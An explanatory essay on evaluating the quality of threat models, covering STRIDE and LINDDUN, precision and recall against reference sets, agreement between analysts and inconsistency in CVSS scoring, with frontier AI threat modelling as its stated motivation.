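# How to tell whether a threat model for advanced AI systems is any good

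## What is a threat model, and what would make one good?

A threat model describes who or what could harm something, by which steps, and under which assumptions. The practice comes from software security, where engineers study a program's design and write down how somebody might abuse it, ideally before it is built.

Practitioners use the term "threat model" loosely. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) points out that "threat" sometimes means the attacker and sometimes the thing that might go wrong. "Threat model" can mean a short statement of what a system must withstand or a full analysis of its design. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports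 interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations, who had no agreed definition of threat modelling but all thought it important.

The quality of threat models now has practical consequences for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and regulators use threat models of catastrophe to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, which safeguards to build and whether a release can go ahead. If a threat model omits a route to harm, nobody tests for it or builds a safeguard against it, and good results on the other tests provide little reassurance. Attackers regularly expose mistakes in software security, but the worst events in AI threat models have never happened, so an error in one can go unnoticed for years.

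### A threat model of a small system

In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft worked through an invented case in which a company called Fabrikam wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople, analyse them on a central server and produce a weekly report. They used STRIDE, a threat-modelling method (a set procedure for producing a threat model) whose name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen laid out its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* before testing the method with students.

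The analyst first draws the system as a data flow diagram, a picture of where information comes from, what handles it and where it rests. A simplified diagram for Fabrikam looks like this:

```
                          trust boundary
                                :
[salesperson]    --sales files--:-->  ( collection )  <--names--  =sales list=
                                :     (    and     )
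[report reader]  <--report------:---  (  analysis  )  <--data-->  =database=
```

Square brackets mark people and systems outside the designers' control, round brackets mark running code, and equals signs mark stored data. Arrows show data flows, and the two-headed arrow shows two. The level of trust changes at the trust boundary, and an attacker might control anything to the left of it.

Hernan and colleagues' first draft showed data going into the database but had no report reader to take it out, because the customer had never mentioned reading the data. Anyone who worked from that draft would have missed the threats to the reports and their readers, however careful the rest of the analysis.

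The analyst also writes down assumptions at this stage. In the Fabrikam case, one assumption is that the database is on the same machine as the code that fills it. If it is on a different machine, the data travelling between them probably needs as much protection as the files that arrive over the internet.

In the second step the analyst matches every element of the diagram with the categories of threat that can affect it.

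| Category | What the attacker does | Example in the Fabrikam system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or program | A fake collection server gathers the sales files |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Someone alters sales figures in transit |
| Repudiation | Does something and plausibly denies it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
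| Information disclosure | Obtains data without authorisation | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable to its users | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of a quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers the system normally withholds | An attacker makes the collection process run hostile code |

The categories to check are spoofing and repudiation for outside parties; tampering, disclosure and denial of service for stored data and data in motion; and all six for running code. The Fabrikam diagram has two outside parties, one process, two data stores and five flows, which makes 4 + 6 + 6 + 15 = 31 combinations to consider. This is a small job because the diagram has only ten elements, while Shostack puts the typical Microsoft diagram at between 10 and 150.

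The third step turns the combinations into concrete threats. Analysts work from threat trees, ready-made diagrams whose branches end in specific attacks, and discard any branch that their assumptions rule out. If the system uses no encryption, for example, they discard attacks on encryption. One branch under "tampering with a data flow" covers replay, in which an attacker sends a valid message a second time. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. Hernan and colleagues admitted that their discussion had overlooked replay up to that point.

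Last, the analyst writes up the threats. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends that each threat name the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. The replay threat would read roughly as follows: a salesperson with a valid login submits the same set of sales twice to a server that does not check for repeats, and the company sends the wrong person to Hawaii. A likely remedy is a unique identifier on every file.

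An analyst can follow all four steps faithfully and still miss a lot. Microsoft itself warns that STRIDE may miss important design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. A university textbook chapter, *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), gives the example of a medical device that a configuration error makes dangerous to the patient, a harm that none of STRIDE's six categories covers. Hernan and colleagues also concede that parts that are safe individually may be unsafe when combined.

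### Judging the method, the document and the analyst

STRIDE is one of many threat modeling methods. Practitioners usually express what these methods have in common as four questions, which appear in the *What is threat modeling?* section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen specialists. The questions are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

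Shostack, who devised the questions, prefers the wording "a good job" in the last one because it is hard to say what would be enough. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that answering this question was at first largely a mechanical matter of checking whether a diagram existed, whether the team had found some threats, and whether anyone had filed them as bugs. He now takes the question to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. He also suggests tracking the answer over time by checking whether hired testers and real incidents reveal fewer or less severe problems.

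None of this gives us a way to measure a threat model's quality. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no well-established way existed, and two years later Shostack listed the choice of measurements among the field's open research problems. Measurement is hard partly because an evaluation of threat modelling can be about the method, the document it produces or the analyst who used it, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

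In *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, Mead (2018) of the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, listed what she wanted from a threat modeling method. It should produce few false alarms, overlook few threats, give the same results whoever applies it, take a reasonable amount of time and have experimental evidence behind it. Her colleagues Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) rated twelve methods on similar criteria in *Threat Modeling*. They acknowledged that no study had covered all twelve and that they could only speculate about how effective most of them were, so their ratings are better read as informed opinion.

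Documents are easier to inspect. Shostack describes checks that the final diagram matches the final code, that the analyst considered every category of threat for every element, and that each threat has a remedy. These checks are worth doing, but the Fabrikam analysis could have passed them without including the replay attack. It already listed a tampering threat for that data flow, which would have satisfied the check on categories.

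Shostack assumed in 2008 that most practitioners at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in recent years. A thin threat model from one of these practitioners is weak evidence against STRIDE. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, researchers have to hold one constant, for instance by having people with the same training use different methods on the same system.

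### Completeness and correctness

A threat model is complete to the extent that it includes the threats that exist, and correct to the extent that the threats it includes are real. Researchers borrow two measures from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Let TP (true positives) be the number of correct threats on an analyst's list, FP (false positives) the number of incorrect ones, and FN (false negatives) the number of real threats missing from it. Then

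$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Suppose a system has 40 real threats and an analyst lists 20, of which 16 are correct. Precision is 16/20 = 0.80 and recall is 16/40 = 0.40. A colleague can find the four mistakes by checking each item, but this won't reveal the 24 real threats missing from the list.

Recall and precision trade off against each other. An analyst who copied out a catalogue of 200 attacks that included all 40 would reach a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.20, and someone else would have to separate those 40 from the other 160. Both measures also count every threat equally, so an analyst with a recall of 0.40 may or may not have listed the one attack that could ruin the company.

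The figure of 40 is the weak point of the calculation. Nobody has a list of all the real threats to a system, so researchers use a reference set, a list they agree to treat as correct. Scandariato and colleagues built theirs from the published threat trees. Two of them decided together which attacks in the catalogue applied to an online newspaper system, given its stated assumptions. They then marked the students' reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260 threats. To count as correct, a threat had to match a branch of a tree, apply under the assumptions and come with a realistic description.

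This procedure is careful, but a student who thought of a real attack that none of the trees included would have lost marks for it. Mead met the same problem when she compared methods. Some methods led teams to report many kinds of threat outside the experts' set, and she noted that these might be false positives "or just unusual".

The size of the reference set also depends on how its makers count threats. An average team faced 214 threats if Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat once for each element it affected, but about 60 if they counted each kind of threat once. They used the lower count to score the students because the course had encouraged teams to report each kind only once. A team with 20 correct threats would have a recall of 0.33 out of 60 threats, but 0.09 out of 214.

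### Agreement between analysts

Reliability is the degree to which different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same result. For two lists of threats, A and B, the simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of threats on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a second analyst studies the same system and finds 14 correct threats, 8 of which the first analyst also found. Together they have found 16 + 14 − 8 = 22 different threats, so the overlap is 8/22, or about 0.36. Chance accounts for some of this overlap, since two people who picked 16 and 14 threats at random from the 40 would share between five and six on average, for an overlap of roughly 0.23.

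Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in cases where two people judge the same items. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters sort 100 threats into high and low risk. They agree that 40 are high and 30 are low, and they disagree on the other 30, with each rater calling 15 of those high. Their observed agreement is 0.70. Each rater called 55 threats high and 45 low, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

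The correction for chance can be large. If the raters had agreed on 65 highs and 5 lows, with the same 30 disagreements, they would still have agreed 70% of the time. But each would have called 80 of the 100 threats high, so chance agreement would have been 0.68 and kappa would have fallen to 0.06. Kappa can't be calculated for open-ended lists, because the formula requires the number of items that both people rejected, and nobody can count the threats that neither analyst thought of.

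High agreement among analysts does not mean their threat models are accurate. If ten analysts work from the first Fabrikam diagram, which omits the report reader, and have the same training and threat trees, they may well produce similar lists, but all ten will lack the threats to the reader. That omission makes the lists less valid, where validity is how well a threat model matches the world. Recall against a reference set has the same limitation, since it measures agreement with the experts who drew up the set.

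Low agreement between analysts does not make a threat model wrong. The two analysts whose lists had an overlap of 0.36 both found real threats, and together they found 22 of the 40, more than either found alone.

### Probabilities and decisions

Many threat models also say how likely each threat is. An analyst is well calibrated if, of all the events they give a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Numbers alone don't ensure calibration. Microsoft's engineers once used DREAD, a scheme that scores threats on scales such as damage and ease of discovery. Shostack complained that it supplied numbers without defining the scales, which made guesswork look like calculation. No record of attacks could prove a score of 7 wrong. Stated probabilities can be checked once enough of the events have either happened or failed to happen. Even calibrated probabilities may be of little use, because someone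 who gives every threat the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose which threat to fix first.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto sets a different test: whether the results are valuable to the people with a stake in the system. In Shostack's example, a team realises that it doesn't need to collect photographs of customers' identity documents, and so doesn't have to protect them. The people Verreydt and colleagues interviewed valued threat modelling partly because it taught developers to think about security at all. Teams can get these benefits from a list of threats with a recall of 0.40. But they can also conclude from such a list that they have covered everything, which is dangerous when they next have to decide whether to release the product.

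## How many threats do trained analysts miss?

In a handful of studies, newly trained teams missed on average between 38% and 69% of the threats in a reference set. Only one study was a controlled experiment, which compared two versions of STRIDE. The others recorded how well teams did with a single method. Nearly all the analysts were master's students, and each group of researchers drew up its own reference set, so the figures depend a good deal on how each study was done.

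### The first STRIDE study

Scandariato and colleagues taught STRIDE to 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed the online newspaper system. They attended three lectures of two and a half hours each and a four-hour supervised lab, then had about ten days to finish the work at home. This is far more training than the two hours Shostack assumed for most practitioners at Microsoft. The students also had a reason to try, since projects made up about half of their final grade.

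The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. The researchers had hoped for more than 0.80 on both, a threshold they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

One team raised the average recall above what most teams achieved. It found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while the weakest team found 8 of 60. Eight of the ten teams had a recall below 0.40, and the median was about 0.26. The best team also drew the smallest diagram, with seven elements, so a narrow scope may have helped. But recall ranged from 0.13 to 0.63 among the four teams whose diagrams had ten elements.

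Teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, about half of it on writing up. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found. With only ten teams, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence that extra time doesn't help. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81). Perhaps those teams understood the task better, or perhaps it felt harder because they did more of it.

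The teams did not all miss the same threat. The largest gap was in denial of service, where they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. The threat trees for that category end in 20 specific attacks, and the researchers had the impression that this number overwhelmed the students. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were too vague to assess.

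The students did not seem to know how much they had missed. They rated the first two steps of STRIDE as easy and the last two as normal, and they gave the same impression when they discussed their results at the final exam. The questionnaire had no direct question about how complete they thought their lists were, but later experimenters asked their participants about this.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the newspaper system before analysing it. Their diagrams were over three times as large, averaging 47 elements, and they spent nearly three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Low recall was evidently not limited to designs without security features, although the sample was small and only one expert marked the reports instead of two.

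These four teams had also written security requirements before they used STRIDE, but had only assumed that some form of login would exist. After the analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. The analysis seems to have been useful to them even though it missed two thirds of the catalogue. However, there was no comparison group, and a second look at the system might have produced some of the same improvements.

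### Two versions of STRIDE

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested two variants of STRIDE. The analyst examines each part of the diagram separately in STRIDE-per-element, and pairs of parts that exchange data in STRIDE-per-interaction. The full results are in Tuma's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021).

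The participants were 110 master's students in 27 teams, and 81% rated their security expertise as limited or worse. After four hours of training, they had four hours to analyse a home monitoring system whose sensors send readings such as temperature and smoke levels to an online service. Every team drew its own diagram, so Tuma built a separate reference set for each one.

Recall was 0.62 for the teams that worked by element and 0.49 for those that worked by interaction (p = 0.028). Precision was 0.60 in both groups, and the number of correct threats per hour did not differ significantly. The difference in recall would no longer be significant after a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests at once (here, the three main comparisons). It hints at an advantage for working by element but is not a strong enough reason to choose that variant.

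The teams that achieved a recall of 0.62 found an average of 14.3 correct threats, fewer than the average of 21.1 in the newspaper study, where recall was 0.36. Their recall was higher because Tuma's reference sets contained only about 23 threats per team, while Scandariato and colleagues' contained about 60. Tuma cautions against comparing the two studies directly because they used different versions of STRIDE.

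The teams also made many more mistakes than the newspaper teams had. The average per-element team reported 14.2 incorrect threats, nearly as many as the correct ones. Most of the students had a fair idea of their accuracy, believing that between 50% and 75% of their threats were correct.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison on the same home monitoring system with 45 students. This time the students worked in pairs, apart from one group of three, and had about two hours. Precision fell to 0.40 by element and 0.43 by interaction. Teams found between five and six correct threats on average, and two teams found none.

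Some of these errors were incomplete answers, because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if its description was missing. At least one team in each group submitted a long list of threat categories with little or no explanation. One pair reported 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. The precision of 0.40 therefore partly measures how well the students followed the instructions.

The per-interaction teams did slightly better in the replication, the reverse of the original result, but the difference was not significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning that any difference fell within a small margin set in advance, but could not show that they were. They did not count the threats that the teams missed, so they could not test the difference in recall, which was the original finding that most needed repeating.

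### Experiments that do not measure completeness

Several other experiments are easy to mistake for evidence about completeness. In 2009 Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it, with misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse a function of the system. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the 63 students in that study tended to identify more threats with attack trees, but the researchers did not assess whether the threats were correct. Some or all of the extra threats may therefore have been errors.

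Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, note that Karpati and colleagues saw a similar advantage for attack trees among practitioners, though it was not statistically significant. Researchers who repeat such comparisons do not always get the same result. Labunets and colleagues, for example, first found that a visual method was better than a textual one for identifying threats, but when they repeated the experiment, the two methods were equivalent in the quality of the threats.

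More recent work has focused on whether people can recognise a correct threat. Mbaka and Tuma designed a study in 2024 that gives participants a list of threats, half of them real and half invented. In one invented threat, an outsider with no privileges submits code to a GitHub repository, which the repository's protection rules would prevent. They piloted the design with 41 students and planned to use it with practitioners, to find out whether a data flow diagram or advice from a language model helps people tell real threats from invented ones.

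*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this type with 98 students in two countries. The students found data flow diagrams useful. However, when they already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they separated real threats from fabricated ones. The experiment tested how well participants check threats, but it couldn't measure how many they would miss, because they were given a ready-made list.

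### Privacy threats and a panel of experts

The best evidence about what a reference set itself can miss comes from research on privacy threats. In *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology*, Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen (2014) used three studies to test LINDDUN, a threat-modelling method that adapts STRIDE to privacy. Its categories include identifiability, where someone can work out whom a piece of data concerns, and linkability, where someone can connect pieces of data. Wuyts (2015) describes the studies in detail in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*.

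The first study had only eight participants, in three teams. Each team had one master's student from a technical course and one or two business students with at least five years' experience auditing information systems. Two teams analysed a system for electronic health records, and the third analysed a smart electricity grid. They had 13 hours, part of which they spent preparing presentations. Together they reported 18 correct threats and 4 incorrect ones and missed 30, for a recall of 0.375. Wuyts reports a precision of 0.85, but the team totals give 0.82.

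In the second study, 54 master's students in 27 pairs analysed a smart metering system that they had already worked on for most of a course. Each pair spent 33 hours on average. Two LINDDUN experts had applied the method to the same system and found 22 threats, which served as a guide for marking. The average pair found 11.75 correct threats, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.56. No pair found the one threat in the "detectability" category, which was that an outsider could notice when a household's meter sent an alarm.

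These results probably overstate how well the students did by a little, because another fourteen withdrew their work from the study and Wuyts excluded eleven more for not following the instructions.

Wuyts also asked the students how complete they thought their lists were. Of those who answered, 58% estimated that they had found between half and three quarters of the threats, and 29% thought they had found more. Wuyts concludes that they overestimated themselves, but they actually found 56% on average, which is within the range most of them chose. It is more worrying that 73% were convinced they had found all the important threats, although they knew their lists were incomplete.

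| Study | Participants | Average size of reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1–2 | 41 students, 10 teams | about 60 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 16 students, 4 teams | – | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma, by element | 14 student teams | about 23 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma, by interaction | 13 student teams | about 23 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
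| Mbaka and Tuma, replication | 45 students, 22 teams | – | 0.40 and 0.43 | not measured |
| Wuyts, first study | 8 students and auditors, 3 teams | 16 | 0.82 | 0.375 |
| Wuyts, second study | 54 students, 27 teams | 22 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

In the third study, Wuyts examined the method instead of the students. Three privacy researchers, one with a doctorate and two doctoral students, received the description of the smart metering system and had about a week to find as many privacy threats as possible. None of them knew LINDDUN, and they worked separately. After Wuyts removed duplicates and a few unrealistic threats, 24 remained. Eleven were among the 22 that the LINDDUN experts had found, and the experts had missed the other 13.

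Some of the new threats were serious. All three researchers pointed out that somebody could infer more facts about a household from its data, even if the data were anonymous. Each also identified some form of excessive data collection or sharing, such as an outside company receiving more information than it needs. LINDDUN's catalogue covered neither problem, so a student could have followed the method perfectly and still missed both. Wuyts later used these gaps to improve the catalogue.

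### How recall changes with a wider reference set

With the 13 new threats, the reference set for the smart metering system grows from 22 to 35. An ideal application of LINDDUN would have found 22 of the 35, or 63%. The average student pair found 11.75 correct threats, so its recall falls to 11.75/35, or about 0.34. The calculation splits the loss into two parts:

$$\frac{11.75}{35} = \frac{11.75}{22} \times \frac{22}{35} \approx 0.53 \times 0.63 \approx 0.34$$

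The first factor shows how well the students used the method, and the second how much of the wider list the method could reach. (The first factor is 0.53 and not the reported 0.56 because Wuyts adjusted the list of 22 to each pair's diagram and assumptions.)

A pair might also have found some of the 13 threats but received no credit, because a threat had to comply with LINDDUN to count as correct. But Wuyts rejected only 1.27 threats per pair for that reason. Even if all of those were among the 13, recall would rise only to about 0.37.

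The newspaper study has the same weakness, and no outside experts looked for additional threats. Its reference set came from STRIDE's own threat trees, so the recall of 0.36 measures how much of that catalogue the students applied and doesn't account for threats outside it.

It is still possible to work out how sensitive the score is. Suppose a reference set contains $N$ threats, of which a team found $TP$. If there are $M$ further real threats outside the set, and the team found $k$ of those, its recall on the wider set is

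$$R_{\text{wide}} = \frac{TP + k}{N + M}$$

The average team in the newspaper study found about 21 of 60 threats and reported five that the researchers marked as incorrect. The following table shows its recall for different values of $M$. The middle column assumes that the team found none of the extra threats, and the last column generously assumes that all five "incorrect" threats were real ones from outside the catalogue.

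| Real threats outside the catalogue | Recall if the team found none of them | Recall if the team found five of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | – |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The row with 35 extra threats assumes that STRIDE's catalogue was as incomplete for the newspaper system as LINDDUN's was for the smart meters. There is no particular reason to think so, since STRIDE is older and has more extensive threat trees. But a wider reference set would almost certainly have lowered recall. Recall rises only if a team found a larger share of the extra threats than of the original ones, and with five candidates at most, that requires fewer than 15 extra threats. The students also had little reason to look outside the catalogue, because the assignment told them to use it.

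Even the list of 35 privacy threats is probably incomplete, since it contains only what five people thought of and a sixth might have added more. So 0.34 is better read as an upper limit on the students' recall than as its true value.

### Would professionals have found more?

The participants were students, and experienced analysts might miss fewer threats. Scandariato and colleagues reply that their students had more training in STRIDE than many people who use it at work. Less convincingly, they also cite some other experiments in which students performed about as well as professionals on tasks such as selecting requirements and estimating how long a project will take. Neither task has much in common with thinking of attacks.

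The LINDDUN studies provide more direct evidence. The teams with experienced auditors had a lower recall than the students (0.375 against 0.56), but they had less than half the time, and auditing experience isn't the same as privacy experience. The three privacy researchers are a better test. They individually found 13, 8 and 9 of the 35 threats on the combined list (a recall of 0.37, 0.23 and 0.26), which is close to the student average of 0.34 on the same list.

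This comparison is rough because the students worked in pairs and had LINDDUN's checklists, while the researchers worked alone from memory. The researchers also looked for different things. The senior one included harms to society, while the other two concentrated on individual users. Still, all three had several years of experience in privacy, and each left out most of the 35 threats on the combined list.

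Experience may change which threats people miss. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) observes that experts tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over the STRIDE categories, while beginners report many tampering, denial-of-service and disclosure threats. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) found in two industrial case studies that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

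According to Mbaka and Tuma's replication, Stevens and colleagues reported very high accuracy in a study with 25 practitioners. But analysts can be highly accurate and still miss many threats, as the newspaper study showed. Professionals may miss fewer threats than the students did, but nothing in these studies suggests that they come close to a complete list.

### One system at a time, and one example per threat

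Each study used only one or two systems, so any single result might be specific to those systems. A system may also lack some types of threat entirely. The smart meters in the study with 27 pairs had no threats in LINDDUN's non-repudiation category, which concerns people who need to be able to deny something they did, such as whistleblowers, so that study doesn't show how well analysts find such threats.

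Average recall did not exceed 0.62 in any of the studies, which covered newspapers, home monitoring, health records and electricity, so it is unlikely that one awkward system produced the low scores. The differences between the studies' scores are harder to interpret, because the studies also differed in method, training, time, team size and reference set. Most of the students had received detailed documentation, about 50 pages in the newspaper case, and those in the home monitoring and smart metering studies had worked on their system throughout a course. Analysts who know less about a system than these students did could well miss more threats.

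Scandariato and colleagues scored the STRIDE students' recall against the list of about 60 kinds of threat, so a team needed only one example of each kind. If it wrote that an attacker could eavesdrop on one data flow, it lost nothing for leaving out the others. Wuyts suggests that recall may have been lower for STRIDE than for LINDDUN because students gave examples instead of listing every instance, but this scoring already allowed for that. Wuyts was stricter with the LINDDUN students, who had to name every element that a threat affected and lost marks for omissions, yet their recall was higher.

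If anything, scoring by kind undercounts the threats that teams miss. Eavesdropping on a public news feed and eavesdropping on customers' passwords are the same kind of threat, so a team that noticed only the first would get the same credit as a team that noticed both.

How much the missed threats matter depends on which threats the team found. In their industrial case studies, Tuma and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which analysts examine the most valuable assets first. Participants using either method found the same number of threats in a given time, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

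## Do different analysts produce the same threat model?

Different analysts usually produce different threat models, although researchers have measured agreement less often than completeness. Analysts can disagree about which threats exist and how serious each listed threat is.

Low recall makes some disagreement about which threats exist almost inevitable. Suppose two analysts each find a share $p$ of the threats in a reference set, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The expected overlap between their lists (the Jaccard index) is roughly

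$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

If each analyst had a recall of 0.36, the average in the newspaper study, the overlap would be about 0.22. For an overlap of 0.80, each analyst would have to find 89% of the threats. At the same recall, real lists probably overlap more, because most people list the threats that are easier to spot.

Even so, the counts from earlier studies show that analysts can have agreed only a little. Scandariato and colleagues let each team choose which part of the newspaper system to analyse. Three teams chose the part that readers and advertisers use, and they found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. The shortest and longest lists can have at most 15 threats in common, so their overlap is at most 15/53, or 0.28. The three privacy researchers who worked separately on the smart metering system found 13, 8 and 9 threats. Their lists have 30 entries in total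 but only 24 different threats, so at least 18 of the 24 appear on only one list.

### Three methods, two systems and more than 250 people

The Software Engineering Institute ran the largest comparison of how consistently teams find threats. Mead reports that it had more than 250 participants, from novices to returning practitioners and professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a system of drones, then learned another method and applied it to the other system.

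The researchers chose three methods with different philosophies. One was a lightweight version of STRIDE from the Ford Motor Company, which represented the checklist approach. Another was Security Cards, a deck of physical cards from the University of Washington for brainstorming about the human impact of an attack and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods.

In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, the team invents a particular attacker and works out what that person would do. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town and then failed to get a job there. He wants revenge, knows the equipment well and can steal a control computer. The team can then infer that he might build a fake pumping station, turn off the alarms and release sewage into the local rivers. Mike is based on a man whom an Australian court convicted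 of causing such a spill in 2000.

For a reference set, Mead used the types of threat that professionals had identified, then looked at how often teams reported each one. Teams using a consistent method will usually find the same types of threat. *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, a blog post from the institute, adds some information about false positives.

| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | Consistency between teams | False positives |
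|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Fewer than with Security Cards | Varied greatly | Not many |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all | Varied substantially | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Only some | Most consistent | Few |

None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This is compatible with the broad coverage of Security Cards, because 23 teams can together find almost every type of threat even if each team finds less than half.

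What a team reported with STRIDE seemed to depend more on its members' background and experience than on the method. That is disappointing, because a checklist should make up for differences in experience. However, Mead notes that STRIDE is meant for a slightly later stage of development, when engineers can draw the system as a data flow diagram, so the test may not have suited it. She also describes consistency in words and charts instead of giving a coefficient, so it is hard to say how large the differences between methods were.

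### Agreement from a narrower search

Persona non Grata is probably consistent partly because its focus is narrow. Teams that think about people like Mike will tend to come up with similar attacks and to overlook threats that don't fit a recognisable villain.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a system has 40 real threats. A broad method gives analysts a 40% chance of finding each one. A narrow method draws their attention to only 10 of the threats but gives them a 90% chance of finding each of those.

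| | Broad method | Narrow method |
|---|---|---|
| Threats an average analyst finds | 16 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Overlap between two analysts | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Threats two analysts find together | about 26 | about 10 |

The narrow method scores far higher on agreement than the broad one, but it misses more than three quarters of the threats. A second analyst adds only about one threat with the narrow method, compared with almost ten with the broad one. Agreement is therefore good evidence for a method only if its users also find a wide range of threats.

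The institute's researchers hoped to get breadth and consistency by combining methods. In their hybrid method, people with different roles brainstorm with Security Cards, then describe the likely attackers and discard those who are implausible or have no realistic means of attack. Discarding attackers should reduce false positives, but it could also remove an unusual threat that only one person took seriously.

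*Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018) describes the results of a study of the hybrid method as inconclusive, but its table of methods marks the hybrid as giving consistent results. The table also marks CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software flaws, as consistent, which later evidence contradicts.

### Scoring the severity of a known flaw

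Scoring a known flaw should be easier than finding threats, since everyone starts from the same description. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) also gives scorers detailed rules for answering eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", those from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and higher scores are "critical". According to the official specification, the score should not depend on who assigns it.

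Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who use CVSS, on average for 6.5 years. Each person scored four of eight flaws. The researchers concentrated on three questions that experienced users had described as difficult, and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{observed variance of the ratings}}{\text{variance if people picked answers at random}}$$

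If people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, this gives 1 − (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.04. Two people picked at random from this group would agree about 52% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected if they both answered by tossing a coin.

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Flaw in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
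| | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| | Interception of network traffic | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| Does a user have to do something? | Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| | Stored cross-site scripting | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Five different flaws | No, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The 0.75 for intercepted traffic is less impressive than it looks. Most of those who disagreed chose "adjacent network", which is next to "network" on the scale, so the coefficient counts their answers as only small disagreements.

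Cross-site scripting means getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected version, the victim has to click a malicious link, while in the stored version the code is already on the site and runs for everyone who visits the page. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as an action by the victim, but 42% of participants did not give that answer.

These disagreements can change a flaw's severity category. Take a cross-site scripting flaw that is easy to exploit over the internet, needs no password, and slightly compromises the confidentiality and integrity of data. The CVSS formula scores it 5.4 (medium) if the analyst judges that a user has to act and that the damage stays within the component, and 7.2 (high) if the analyst judges the opposite on both points.

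The question about spreading damage, which CVSS calls "scope", caused the most trouble. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." About 60% said that damage from the two cross-site scripting flaws would not spread, but the official examples imply that it would, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

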